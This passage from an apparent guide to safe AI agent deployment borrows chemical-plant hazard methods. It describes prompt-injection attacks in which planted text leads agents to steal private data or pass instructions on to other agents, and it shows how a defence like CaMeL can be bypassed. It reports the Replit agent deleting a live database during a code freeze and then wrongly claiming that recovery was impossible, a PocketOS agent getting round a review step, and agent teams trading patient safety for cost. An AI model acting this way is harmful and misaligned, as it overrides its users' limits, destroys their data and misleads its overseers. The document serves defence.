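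Bengio and colleagues dispute part of this. They argue that a system can design good experiments from its probability estimates without pursuing goals, so science may not need agents. But they accept that many human tasks require agency, and they observe that the leading AI companies are now concentrating on building agents, as Branwen's argument would predict. Still, a prediction about competition does not show that an agent is the best choice for a particular job. If a workflow processes invoices as well as an agent does, a company gives up very little by choosing the workflow.

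The dispute is therefore about how much of an agent's usefulness comes from the freedom that makes it dangerous. In Chemical Engineering Progress, Hendershot finds it hard to imagine making petrol that isn't flammable, because flammability is the property people want. But the gas that exploded at Kleen Energy was being used to clean pipes, and its flammability didn't help with that. Similarly, an agent doesn't need the freedom to choose its own steps to process most invoices, but that freedom is much of the reason to use one to investigate a security incident, where each search depends on what the last one found.

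Hendershot adds that a petrol manufacturer can still keep smaller quantities on site and use safer equipment. Clinton's read-only incident agent is an example of the same approach, since it can still choose which logs to read and in what order.

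## Step three: separate abilities that are dangerous together

The first two steps assess each tool and permission separately, so they miss hazards that arise only when tools or permissions are combined. Bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, for example, can sit in the same cupboard for years without harm, but mixing them releases a toxic gas.

### What lists of dangerous chemicals missed

A runaway reaction burst a vessel at a Morton International plant in New Jersey in 1998. The accident led the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) to study reactive chemicals across American industry, according to CSB's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*. The study, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), covered 167 serious incidents between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. CSB's later *Status Change Summary* for one of the study's recommendations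 states that more than half of the incidents involved chemicals not covered by the standards of either OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, or the EPA.

In ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002), the board explains that OSHA's standard relied on a limited list of individual chemicals that are reactive in themselves. But a substance that is fairly harmless alone can become dangerous when heated or combined with another.

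The study shows that a site could check every chemical against the official lists and still miss a serious hazard. It doesn't show that mixtures caused more than half of the incidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reports that the board's definition of a reactive hazard includes single chemicals as well as mixtures. In over 90 per cent of the incidents, the information needed to prevent the accident was already documented and public, according to OSHA (2004).

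### Three abilities that allow theft

An agent's permissions can combine in a similar way. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three abilities that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and a way to send information out. Willison, a software developer who coined "prompt injection", argues that the combination is dangerous because models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read.

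The third ability is easy to overlook. Any web request can carry information in its address, so a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link to click may be enough to provide it. A single tool can also provide all three abilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. An agent could use it to read comments that anyone can post, open private projects, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

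Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an attack on an imaginary email assistant. An attacker sends a spam email containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant reads them in the inbox, collects the owner's private emails, and forwards them to the attacker with its ordinary tool for sending mail. The owner had deliberately granted every permission the assistant used. Removing any one of these three abilities stops the attack, though where it stops depends on which one is removed.

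| Change to the assistant | Where the attack stops | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It reads only mail from trusted senders | The instructions never reach the model | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| It works in a test mailbox with nothing private in it | The assistant obeys, but finds nothing worth stealing | Help with the real inbox |
| It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The private emails can't leave | Automatic replies to new contacts |

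Denying the agent access to private data is more dependable than the other changes, because an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account and a person can approve a draft without reading it. But without that data, the agent often can't do its job.

The refund agent shows how a restriction can look stronger than it is. Step one limited it to emailing customers who have asked for a refund, but a thief can join that group by asking for one. A better restriction would limit the agent's lookups to the account of the customer it is answering, so that a thief could see only their own order history. The order system has to take the customer's identity from a verified login, because a thief could persuade the model to supply someone else's name.

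### The Rule of Two

Meta turned the three abilities into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

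Meta's Rule of Two covers damage as well as the theft that concerned Willison. A malicious email could make an agent delete a company's database even if the agent can't send information out of the company, so the lethal trifecta need not be present. The agent would still break the Rule of Two, because it reads untrustworthy text, reaches a sensitive system and can change it. Willison also tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three abilities together, while Meta accepts all three under supervision.

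Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal systems. Any malicious instructions from the web would still be in the text the model reads, so the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those internal systems.

The rule's main weakness is that two abilities can be enough to do harm. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can post from a company's public account could be tricked into publishing a scam, even with no access to anything private. Yet a diagram in Meta's article labels every pair "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted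 input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes another gap, in which each agent in a team can have few permissions while the team as a whole has too many. Checking the agents one at a time will miss this. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. PocketOS's agent, for instance, deleted the company's database without a malicious instruction.

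### A compatibility table for tools

Chemical sites often use compatibility charts, which list substances along two sides of a grid and mark the pairs that people must keep apart. A deployer can make a similar chart for an agent's tools, starting by labeling each tool with the abilities it provides. Suppose the refund agent has these five tools.

| Tool | Brings in outsiders' text | Reads private data | Changes something or sends information out |
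|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current email | Yes | No | No |
| Look up any order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track a parcel | No | No | No |
| Pay a refund | No | No | Yes |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |

People are most likely to miss the first "Yes" label for order lookups. The database belongs to the shop, but customers type the delivery notes in it, so a thief could put instructions there. The parcel tracker has no labels because it accepts only tracking numbers that the shop has issued and returns only a date. A tracker that returned the courier's whole web page would bring in outsiders' text.

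The next step is to consider each pair.

| | Read the current email | Look up any order | Track a parcel | Pay a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up any order | Acceptable if nothing can leave | | | |
| Track a parcel | Acceptable | Acceptable | | |
| Pay a refund | An email could trigger payments | A delivery note could trigger payments | Acceptable | |
| Send an email | A stranger could send scams from the shop's address | A delivery note could make the agent send out customers' data | Acceptable | Acceptable |

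Checking pairs of tools is not enough, because some hazards need three. For example, an agent might be able to read web pages, open personnel files and load images from any website. Each pair of these tools is fairly harmless, but with all three, a malicious web page could make the agent put an employee's salary into the address of an image request. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to check by hand. It is easier to combine the labels of all the agent's tools and check whether they include all three labels in a dangerous combination.

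For the refund agent, the grid supports the fixed workflow from step two. In that workflow, the model that reads the email only picks a reason for the refund, and ordinary code does the rest. If a model also needs to see the order, it should get a version without the delivery notes. The confirmation email should use a fixed template so a stranger can't put a scam in it.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

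Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six general designs for this kind of separation. Agents built with any of them can't carry out arbitrary tasks, and most of the designs still leave an attacker some influence.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen, by writing the request |
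| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that one answer wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the value that the reading model returns |
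| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Corrupt the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce can leave a malicious file with very little influence over the agent. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file included, but could have achieved the same thing by submitting a real invoice.

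### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send today's schedule to their boss, John.

1. A planning model sees only the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to John.
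2. An interpreter, which is software that carries out the program line by line, fetches the calendar entries. The planning model never sees them.
3. The second model formats the entries. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the calendar can change the wording of the email but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that data inherits the same restrictions.
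5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. One policy might allow private data to go only to people who are entitled to read it.

Fixing the program in advance prevents an attacker from choosing the actions, but the attacker may still be able to supply harmful data for them. If the user had asked CaMeL to send the schedule to the address in John's latest email, an attacker could have supplied that address. The policy check is meant to stop the schedule from going to the wrong person.

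That check is an active safeguard, and it can fail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a way around CaMeL's record of private data. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if their bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the interpreter doesn't record that the mark now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send the mark to an outsider.

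### How well CaMeL performs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Testers hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, then measure how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tests from 2026 support the security claim, but most found a much larger drop in task performance.

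*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools between several agents and tested the agents with and without CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the original AgentDojo benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with its data policies on and off. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) built a harder benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks. The tests used different models, so rows can be compared only within the same test.

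| Test | Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with tools divided between agents, five models | None | 28–87%, depending on the model | 0–36% |
| The same | CaMeL, data policies off | Substantially fewer | 0–0.5% |
| Original AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, data policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
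| The same | CaMeL, data policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 53% | 38% |
| The same | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The 30 per cent figure may be pessimistic, because the SecureClaw paper had to adapt CaMeL to its test and compared it with the paper's own system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

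Part of the loss comes from the data policies. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to take the account number from the bill, but a strict policy forbids payments based on untrusted text. The rest comes from planning in advance. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's tasks require an agent to change its plan, whereas all of AgentDyn's do. On a shopping site, for example, an agent may discover at the checkout that it has to log in first. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn suggests that the design suits only predictable jobs, though it doesn't mean CaMeL would be useless in an office.

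CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without data policies cut task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their AgentDojo test without CaMeL. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed. The case for using CaMeL with such a model therefore depends mostly on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

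Newer designs try to recover some of the lost work. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planning model can specify in advance which pieces of untrusted data to accept, such as the account number on a bill. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked Randori to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separation can't prevent this, because the user has asked the agent to pay whoever the file names.

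Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, since the planning model can't look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice. This retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add a branch, but can make the agent take the wrong one by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting each branch to particular tools and destinations.

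### When separation fails

Dividing abilities between agents doesn't help if one agent can pass an attacker's instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL without data policies. One read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outsider, then asked the coordinator to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack.

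The first two agents treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent therefore planned both a Slack message to Julie and an email to the outsider. In the AgentDojo test, every attack that got past CaMeL worked this way.

The researchers solved this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains information from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A simpler system can get some of the same protection by letting agents exchange only numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list, as in the refund workflow.

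Shared memory causes the same problem more slowly. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how injected instructions can alter the memory files of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer, and continue to affect the agent after a restart. This can defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time. On Monday, an agent might read a malicious web page and save a note about it. On Tuesday, in a new session without web access, it might read the note, open private files and send an email. If any session that reads outsiders' text can write to the memory, the deployer should label the memory as outsiders' text too.

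If agents share memory or exchange free text, it is safest to combine their labels as if they were one agent. Alhindi's system can check a whole team more precisely before the team starts. It runs each agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating system core. Researchers have mathematically proved that seL4 enforces permissions in certain configurations. A file lists every permitted connection, and nobody can add one while the team is running. On AgentDojo, limiting agents in this way reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48 to 7 per cent without a significant loss of completed tasks.

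The proof covers which connections an agent can use, but not whether it uses them sensibly. In Alhindi's example, a team of agents handles a company's bills. One agent approves payments and another makes them. Neither can pay a supplier alone, but if both rely on the same forged invoice, an attacker only has to deceive the team once. So another agent compares each invoice with the company's own orders and receipts, which a supplier's email can't change. This offers more protection than having a third agent read the invoice.

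## Step four: limit and simplify the actions that remain

After the first three steps, the refund agent still has to pay refunds, and a coding agent still has to change software. A deployer can't remove these actions, but can limit the damage each one can do and get rid of complications that lead to mistakes. Process engineers call these strategies moderating and simplifying.

### Making each action milder

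At 21°C, pure ammonia has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so a plant has to keep it in a pressure vessel, and a leak quickly turns into a toxic cloud. Edwards (2014), in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, explains that a 19 per cent solution in water does not boil when it escapes, so it can't form a large cloud. Storing chlorine at a lower temperature also limits the size of the cloud a leak can form. Lowering the temperature and pressure inside a process has a similar effect. The reactors at Flixborough ran at 155°C and 10 atmospheres, so much of the cyclohexane turned to vapour as it escaped.

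The National Research Council committee counts both dilution and refrigeration as forms of moderation. An ammonia solution stays dilute if the power fails, but staff can shut off refrigeration, as they did at Bhopal. Low pressure is dependable if the equipment can't produce higher pressure, and less dependable if a valve is holding the pressure down.

The measures that make an agent's actions milder vary in the same way.

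| Measure | Inherent if | Only a safeguard if |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a copy | The agent has no login for the original | The agent can reach both and has instructions to use the copy |
| Stage changes before release | The agent has no means of releasing them | The agent can release them but normally waits |
| Delay deletion | Rarely, because an administrator can usually shorten the delay | A setting keeps deleted data for 48 hours |
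| Cap spending | The account holds only the capped amount | Software compares each payment with a limit |
| Cap batch size | The agent receives only 50 records at a time | The agent can reach every record, but software rejects large batches |
| Slow the rate | Each action needs something slow, such as a person packing a parcel | Software counts requests and blocks the excess |

A limit on speed gives people time to react but does not limit the total loss. Suppose the shop lets the refund agent make 3 payments a minute instead of 30, which is still plenty for 600 requests a day. In the 20 minutes that staff need to stop it, the agent could lose 3 × 20 × $500 = $30,000 instead of $300,000. If nobody notices for eight hours, the loss could reach 3 × 480 × $500 = $720,000.

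A cap on total refunds would prevent that. The shop normally refunds about 600 × $40 = $24,000 a day, so a cap of $40,000 would rarely block legitimate refunds. It should apply to any 24-hour period rather than each calendar day. Otherwise, an agent that went wrong at 11pm could spend one day's allowance before midnight and another after.

A delay makes an action reversible only while the delay lasts. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and the service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, the archive is permanently lost on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Delayed deletion can also create a small privacy hazard, because customers' data stay on the system after the company has agreed to erase them. Some actions can't be undone once they are carried out. For example, a company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, but it can't recall them after they are sent.

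### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that the agent ran the command "db:push" without asking. A command like this usually changes a database's structure to match the app's code.

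Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The development and live versions of the app also shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The only protection was therefore a procedure that the agent itself had to follow.

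Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked at empty query results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

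The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. It also questions whether "production" is the right word for a quickly built project that Lemkin was using to test the tool. That is a fair point about how much harm the deletion did, but a company with paying customers could have had the same kind of shared database.

Lemkin's data survived because the agent's command did not reach the saved versions, but PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't be used to delete it. Practising a restore beforehand is also sensible, so that operators know whether recovery is possible without asking the agent.

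### What Replit changed

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would give each app separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system, make the agent consult Replit's documentation, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

Separating the development and live databases would have done the most to prevent this accident. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads a copy of it when it needs to check something. With this arrangement, the agent's command would have damaged only the development database.

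The agent can still affect live data in one way. If it changes the structure of the development database, such as by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the live database when a user publishes an update. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. These safeguards are useful, but a user in a hurry can still make a mistake. For example, if someone renames a column and does not confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the data in it.

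A user who notices a problem in time can restore the live database to an earlier point. Replit keeps up to 7 days of history on its Core plan and up to 28 on its Pro and Teams plans. Restoring the data does not restore the app's code, so the two may no longer match.

The separation has also annoyed some users. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one developer asks how to go back to a single database. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the arrangement that failed in July 2025.

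### Clear names and no hidden modes

Edwards gives two examples of simplifying a plant. Engineers can weld pipes that carry highly toxic chemicals instead of bolting them together, which leaves fewer joints to leak. They can also build vessels strong enough to withstand a full vacuum, so that an operator who creates one by mistake does not crush them.

Confusing names are easy to remove from an agent's environment. On Replit, a setting in the development workspace can read "REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production", although the workspace uses the development database. The setting describes Replit's own platform, not the user's app. An agent that doesn't know this could easily mistake the development database for the live one when checking whether a command is safe to run. The two databases should have different names, and preferably different logins, so that a command written for one fails on the other.

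A hidden mode is a condition that changes what an action does without any visible sign. Railway had one until late April 2026, because customers could undo a deletion within 48 hours unless software had requested it. Another customer lost data this way eleven days before the PocketOS accident. In *Postgres volume lost (2026)*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that customer asks for help with a database volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

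Railway's documentation warned that such deletions were permanent, but a warning that depends on every customer reading it is a procedural safeguard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the window now covers software requests too. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups, and describes the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway already let customers review staged changes before they took effect, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that review by sending its request through an older route. A deletion can cause serious disruption even when the data is recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage.

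### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Simplifying may also mean using fewer agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

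In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but the researchers had made these goals incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so to catch 95 per cent, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 and spend (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

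To save money, teams of agents let their programs miss more sepsis cases than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The other main task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, although the false articles were mostly the popular ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or its record on a different task.

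Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

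The researchers also tried changing how the teams worked. The table shows average results across the five models on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, not statistically significant |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points |
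| Team with both a specification and a lead | +32 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the news task, the specification and safety lead together brought most models close to the single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

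### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share something limited, such as a calendar or a budget. It compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could message each other. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four simulated settings, which together covered 77 scenarios.

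| Setting and measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of work finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for a software release: value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
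| Group orders and bookings: one person's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Different problems caused these gaps, so no single remedy worked everywhere. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved teams of every size. When the lead also had instructions to prioritise the most valuable work, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

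In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or a place on a waiting list. Instructions forbidding this, along with a few other directions, raised the teams' success rate to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. Those scores are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not receive the new instructions. In the runs the researchers compared, Opus 5 teams scored 81 per cent without direct messages and 70 per cent with them, because they could still coordinate through the calendar and shared patient notes.

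In group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent often had not received it before checking out. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the check. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference.

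Copies of one model can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity (2026)*, groups of nine agents divided their requests between two services that could together complete eight jobs. When all the agents in a group saw the same record of past successes, groups of each of the five models left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the unused capacity.

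### One broad agent or several narrow ones

With several agents, each can have less access, which makes the separation in step three possible. AWS treats dividing work among specialised agents as the foundation for its other controls. However, an agent that coordinates the others has more access. In a real clinic, it would see every patient's messages, and a malicious instruction in one of them could affect everyone's appointments.

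Dividing work among several agents creates more interactions. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026), a survey of 70 agent projects, found that projects with deeper coordination between agents also tended to have more machinery for managing the information the agents work from. Process engineers face a similar choice between one large production line and several smaller ones. Hendershot's 2012 article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) recommends considering this choice during detailed design. Rhône-Poulenc faced the same choice at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, when it decided against four small methyl isocyanate generators.

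Srinivasan and colleagues' results are not evidence against narrow access, because their teams divided the work but let all eight coders edit files in the same workspace. The teams had the drawbacks of several agents without the main safety benefit, which is limiting what each agent can access.

A deployer should split an agent where parts of the job need different access, not simply where the job has several stages. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices for a company. Having one agent read the emails and another make the payments limits what a malicious email can do, provided the first passes on only an invoice number and the second looks it up in the company's own records. Splitting the payment work further among agents that check the date, the amount and the supplier adds little protection if they all use the same login. It also creates more chances for misunderstanding,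 since eight agents that can all message each other form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2).

One way to check a proposed split is to compare the maximum credible loss before and after. If one of the new agents could still cause nearly the same loss as the original, and outsiders could influence it just as easily, a single agent is probably the better choice.

If the split is worthwhile, somebody still has to be responsible for the whole result. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' study could edit every file, but giving a lead that much power would undo much of the benefit of narrow access. A lead that could test the whole system and stop it, but not change it, would be safer. In the closest arrangement in the study, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who could read files but not edit them. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, but it depended on the coders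 noticing problems, so it did not test a lead that looks for problems itself.

The company can also test both a single agent and a team of agents before choosing. It could plant 20 faults that are visible only to someone looking at the whole job, such as two invoices with different numbers for the same delivery. If the single agent catches 18 and the team catches 9, the team needs a better lead or fewer members.

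When agents work for different people, one coordinator is usually simpler than separate agents if those people may see each other's requests, as colleagues sharing a computing budget often can. Patients at a clinic usually may not see each other's requests, so their agents should stay separate. The booking system should then decide who has priority and make each agent read the latest information before it changes an appointment.

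## Step five: calculate how much the remaining safeguards must do

After the first four steps, an agent can usually still do some harm. The deployer must then decide whether classifiers and human approval reduce the remaining risk enough, or whether to redesign the job. Process engineers make this decision with layer of protection analysis.

### How layer of protection analysis works

Companies developed the method in the 1990s as a streamlined way to assess risk, according to AIChE. The analyst picks one accident, estimates how often something happens that could start it, and lists the safeguards that could stop it. Each safeguard has a probability of failing when it is needed. The calculation is:

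accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of the first safeguard × failure probability of the second, and so on

If the result is higher than the company will tolerate, the company needs another safeguard or a different design. The inputs are order-of-magnitude estimates, so a result of 0.04 accidents a year is effectively the same as 0.05.

The figures in this example are invented. An agent carries out 24,000 tasks a year on a company's live customer database. It attempts something destructive, such as deleting a table that it has mistaken for test data, once in 10,000 tasks. That makes 2.4 attempts a year, and each one that succeeds costs $5 million. An employee and a classifier must both approve every change. The employee misses 1 in 5 of the destructive changes, and the classifier misses 1 in 10.

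2.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.048 losses a year

That is one loss about every 21 years, at an average cost of 0.048 × $5 million = $240,000 a year.

The company can also work backwards to find how good the safeguards must be. If it will tolerate this loss once in 100 years, or 0.01 times a year, the safeguards together can miss at most 0.01 ÷ 2.4, or about 1 in 240 attempts, but these two miss 1 in 50.

### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

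The failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, as the safety consultancy Primatech points out. In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together for one reason, as they did at Bhopal.

The calculation that is always correct is:

chance that both miss = chance that the classifier misses × chance that the employee misses an action the classifier has already missed

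In the example, the last number is 0.2 only if the employee is as good at spotting the classifier's misses as at spotting anything else. But the classifier probably misses the actions that look most harmless, and these are likely to fool the employee too. If the employee misses everything the classifier misses, approval prevents no additional losses and the last number is 1. The company then suffers 2.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 losses a year, or one about every four years, at an average cost of $1.2 million.

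Companies have made this mistake. In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield, England, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Regulators later asked fuel storage sites to analyse the risk of overfilling their tanks. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes an error that reviewers found in one site's analysis. One operator read the tank's gauge, and a second checked the level by dipping the tank. The site gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million.

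Chambers and Pearson objected that operators who work together are likely to depend on each other. According to the British guidance they cite, a second check may not reduce errors much, and sometimes does not reduce them at all. Specialists at the regulator also thought that 1 in 1,000 was a very low error rate for a person, and that a site claiming it should have strong evidence. Other sites counted an alarm as a safeguard without accounting for the operator who had to respond to it, or relied on two alarms that both depended on the same valve.

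*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists situations in which the regulator would not count an operator as an independent safeguard, including when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time. An employee who approves an agent's actions by reading the agent's description of them, in between other work, has both problems.

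### How often people approve dangerous actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). They could still be reviewing carefully, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 per cent.

A better test is to give people a request known to be dangerous and see whether they block it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked it. They blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

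The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than employees protecting their company's database. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for replacing these requests with a classifier. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so far below the 80 per cent assumed in the example that a deployer should test its own reviewers before assuming 80 per cent.

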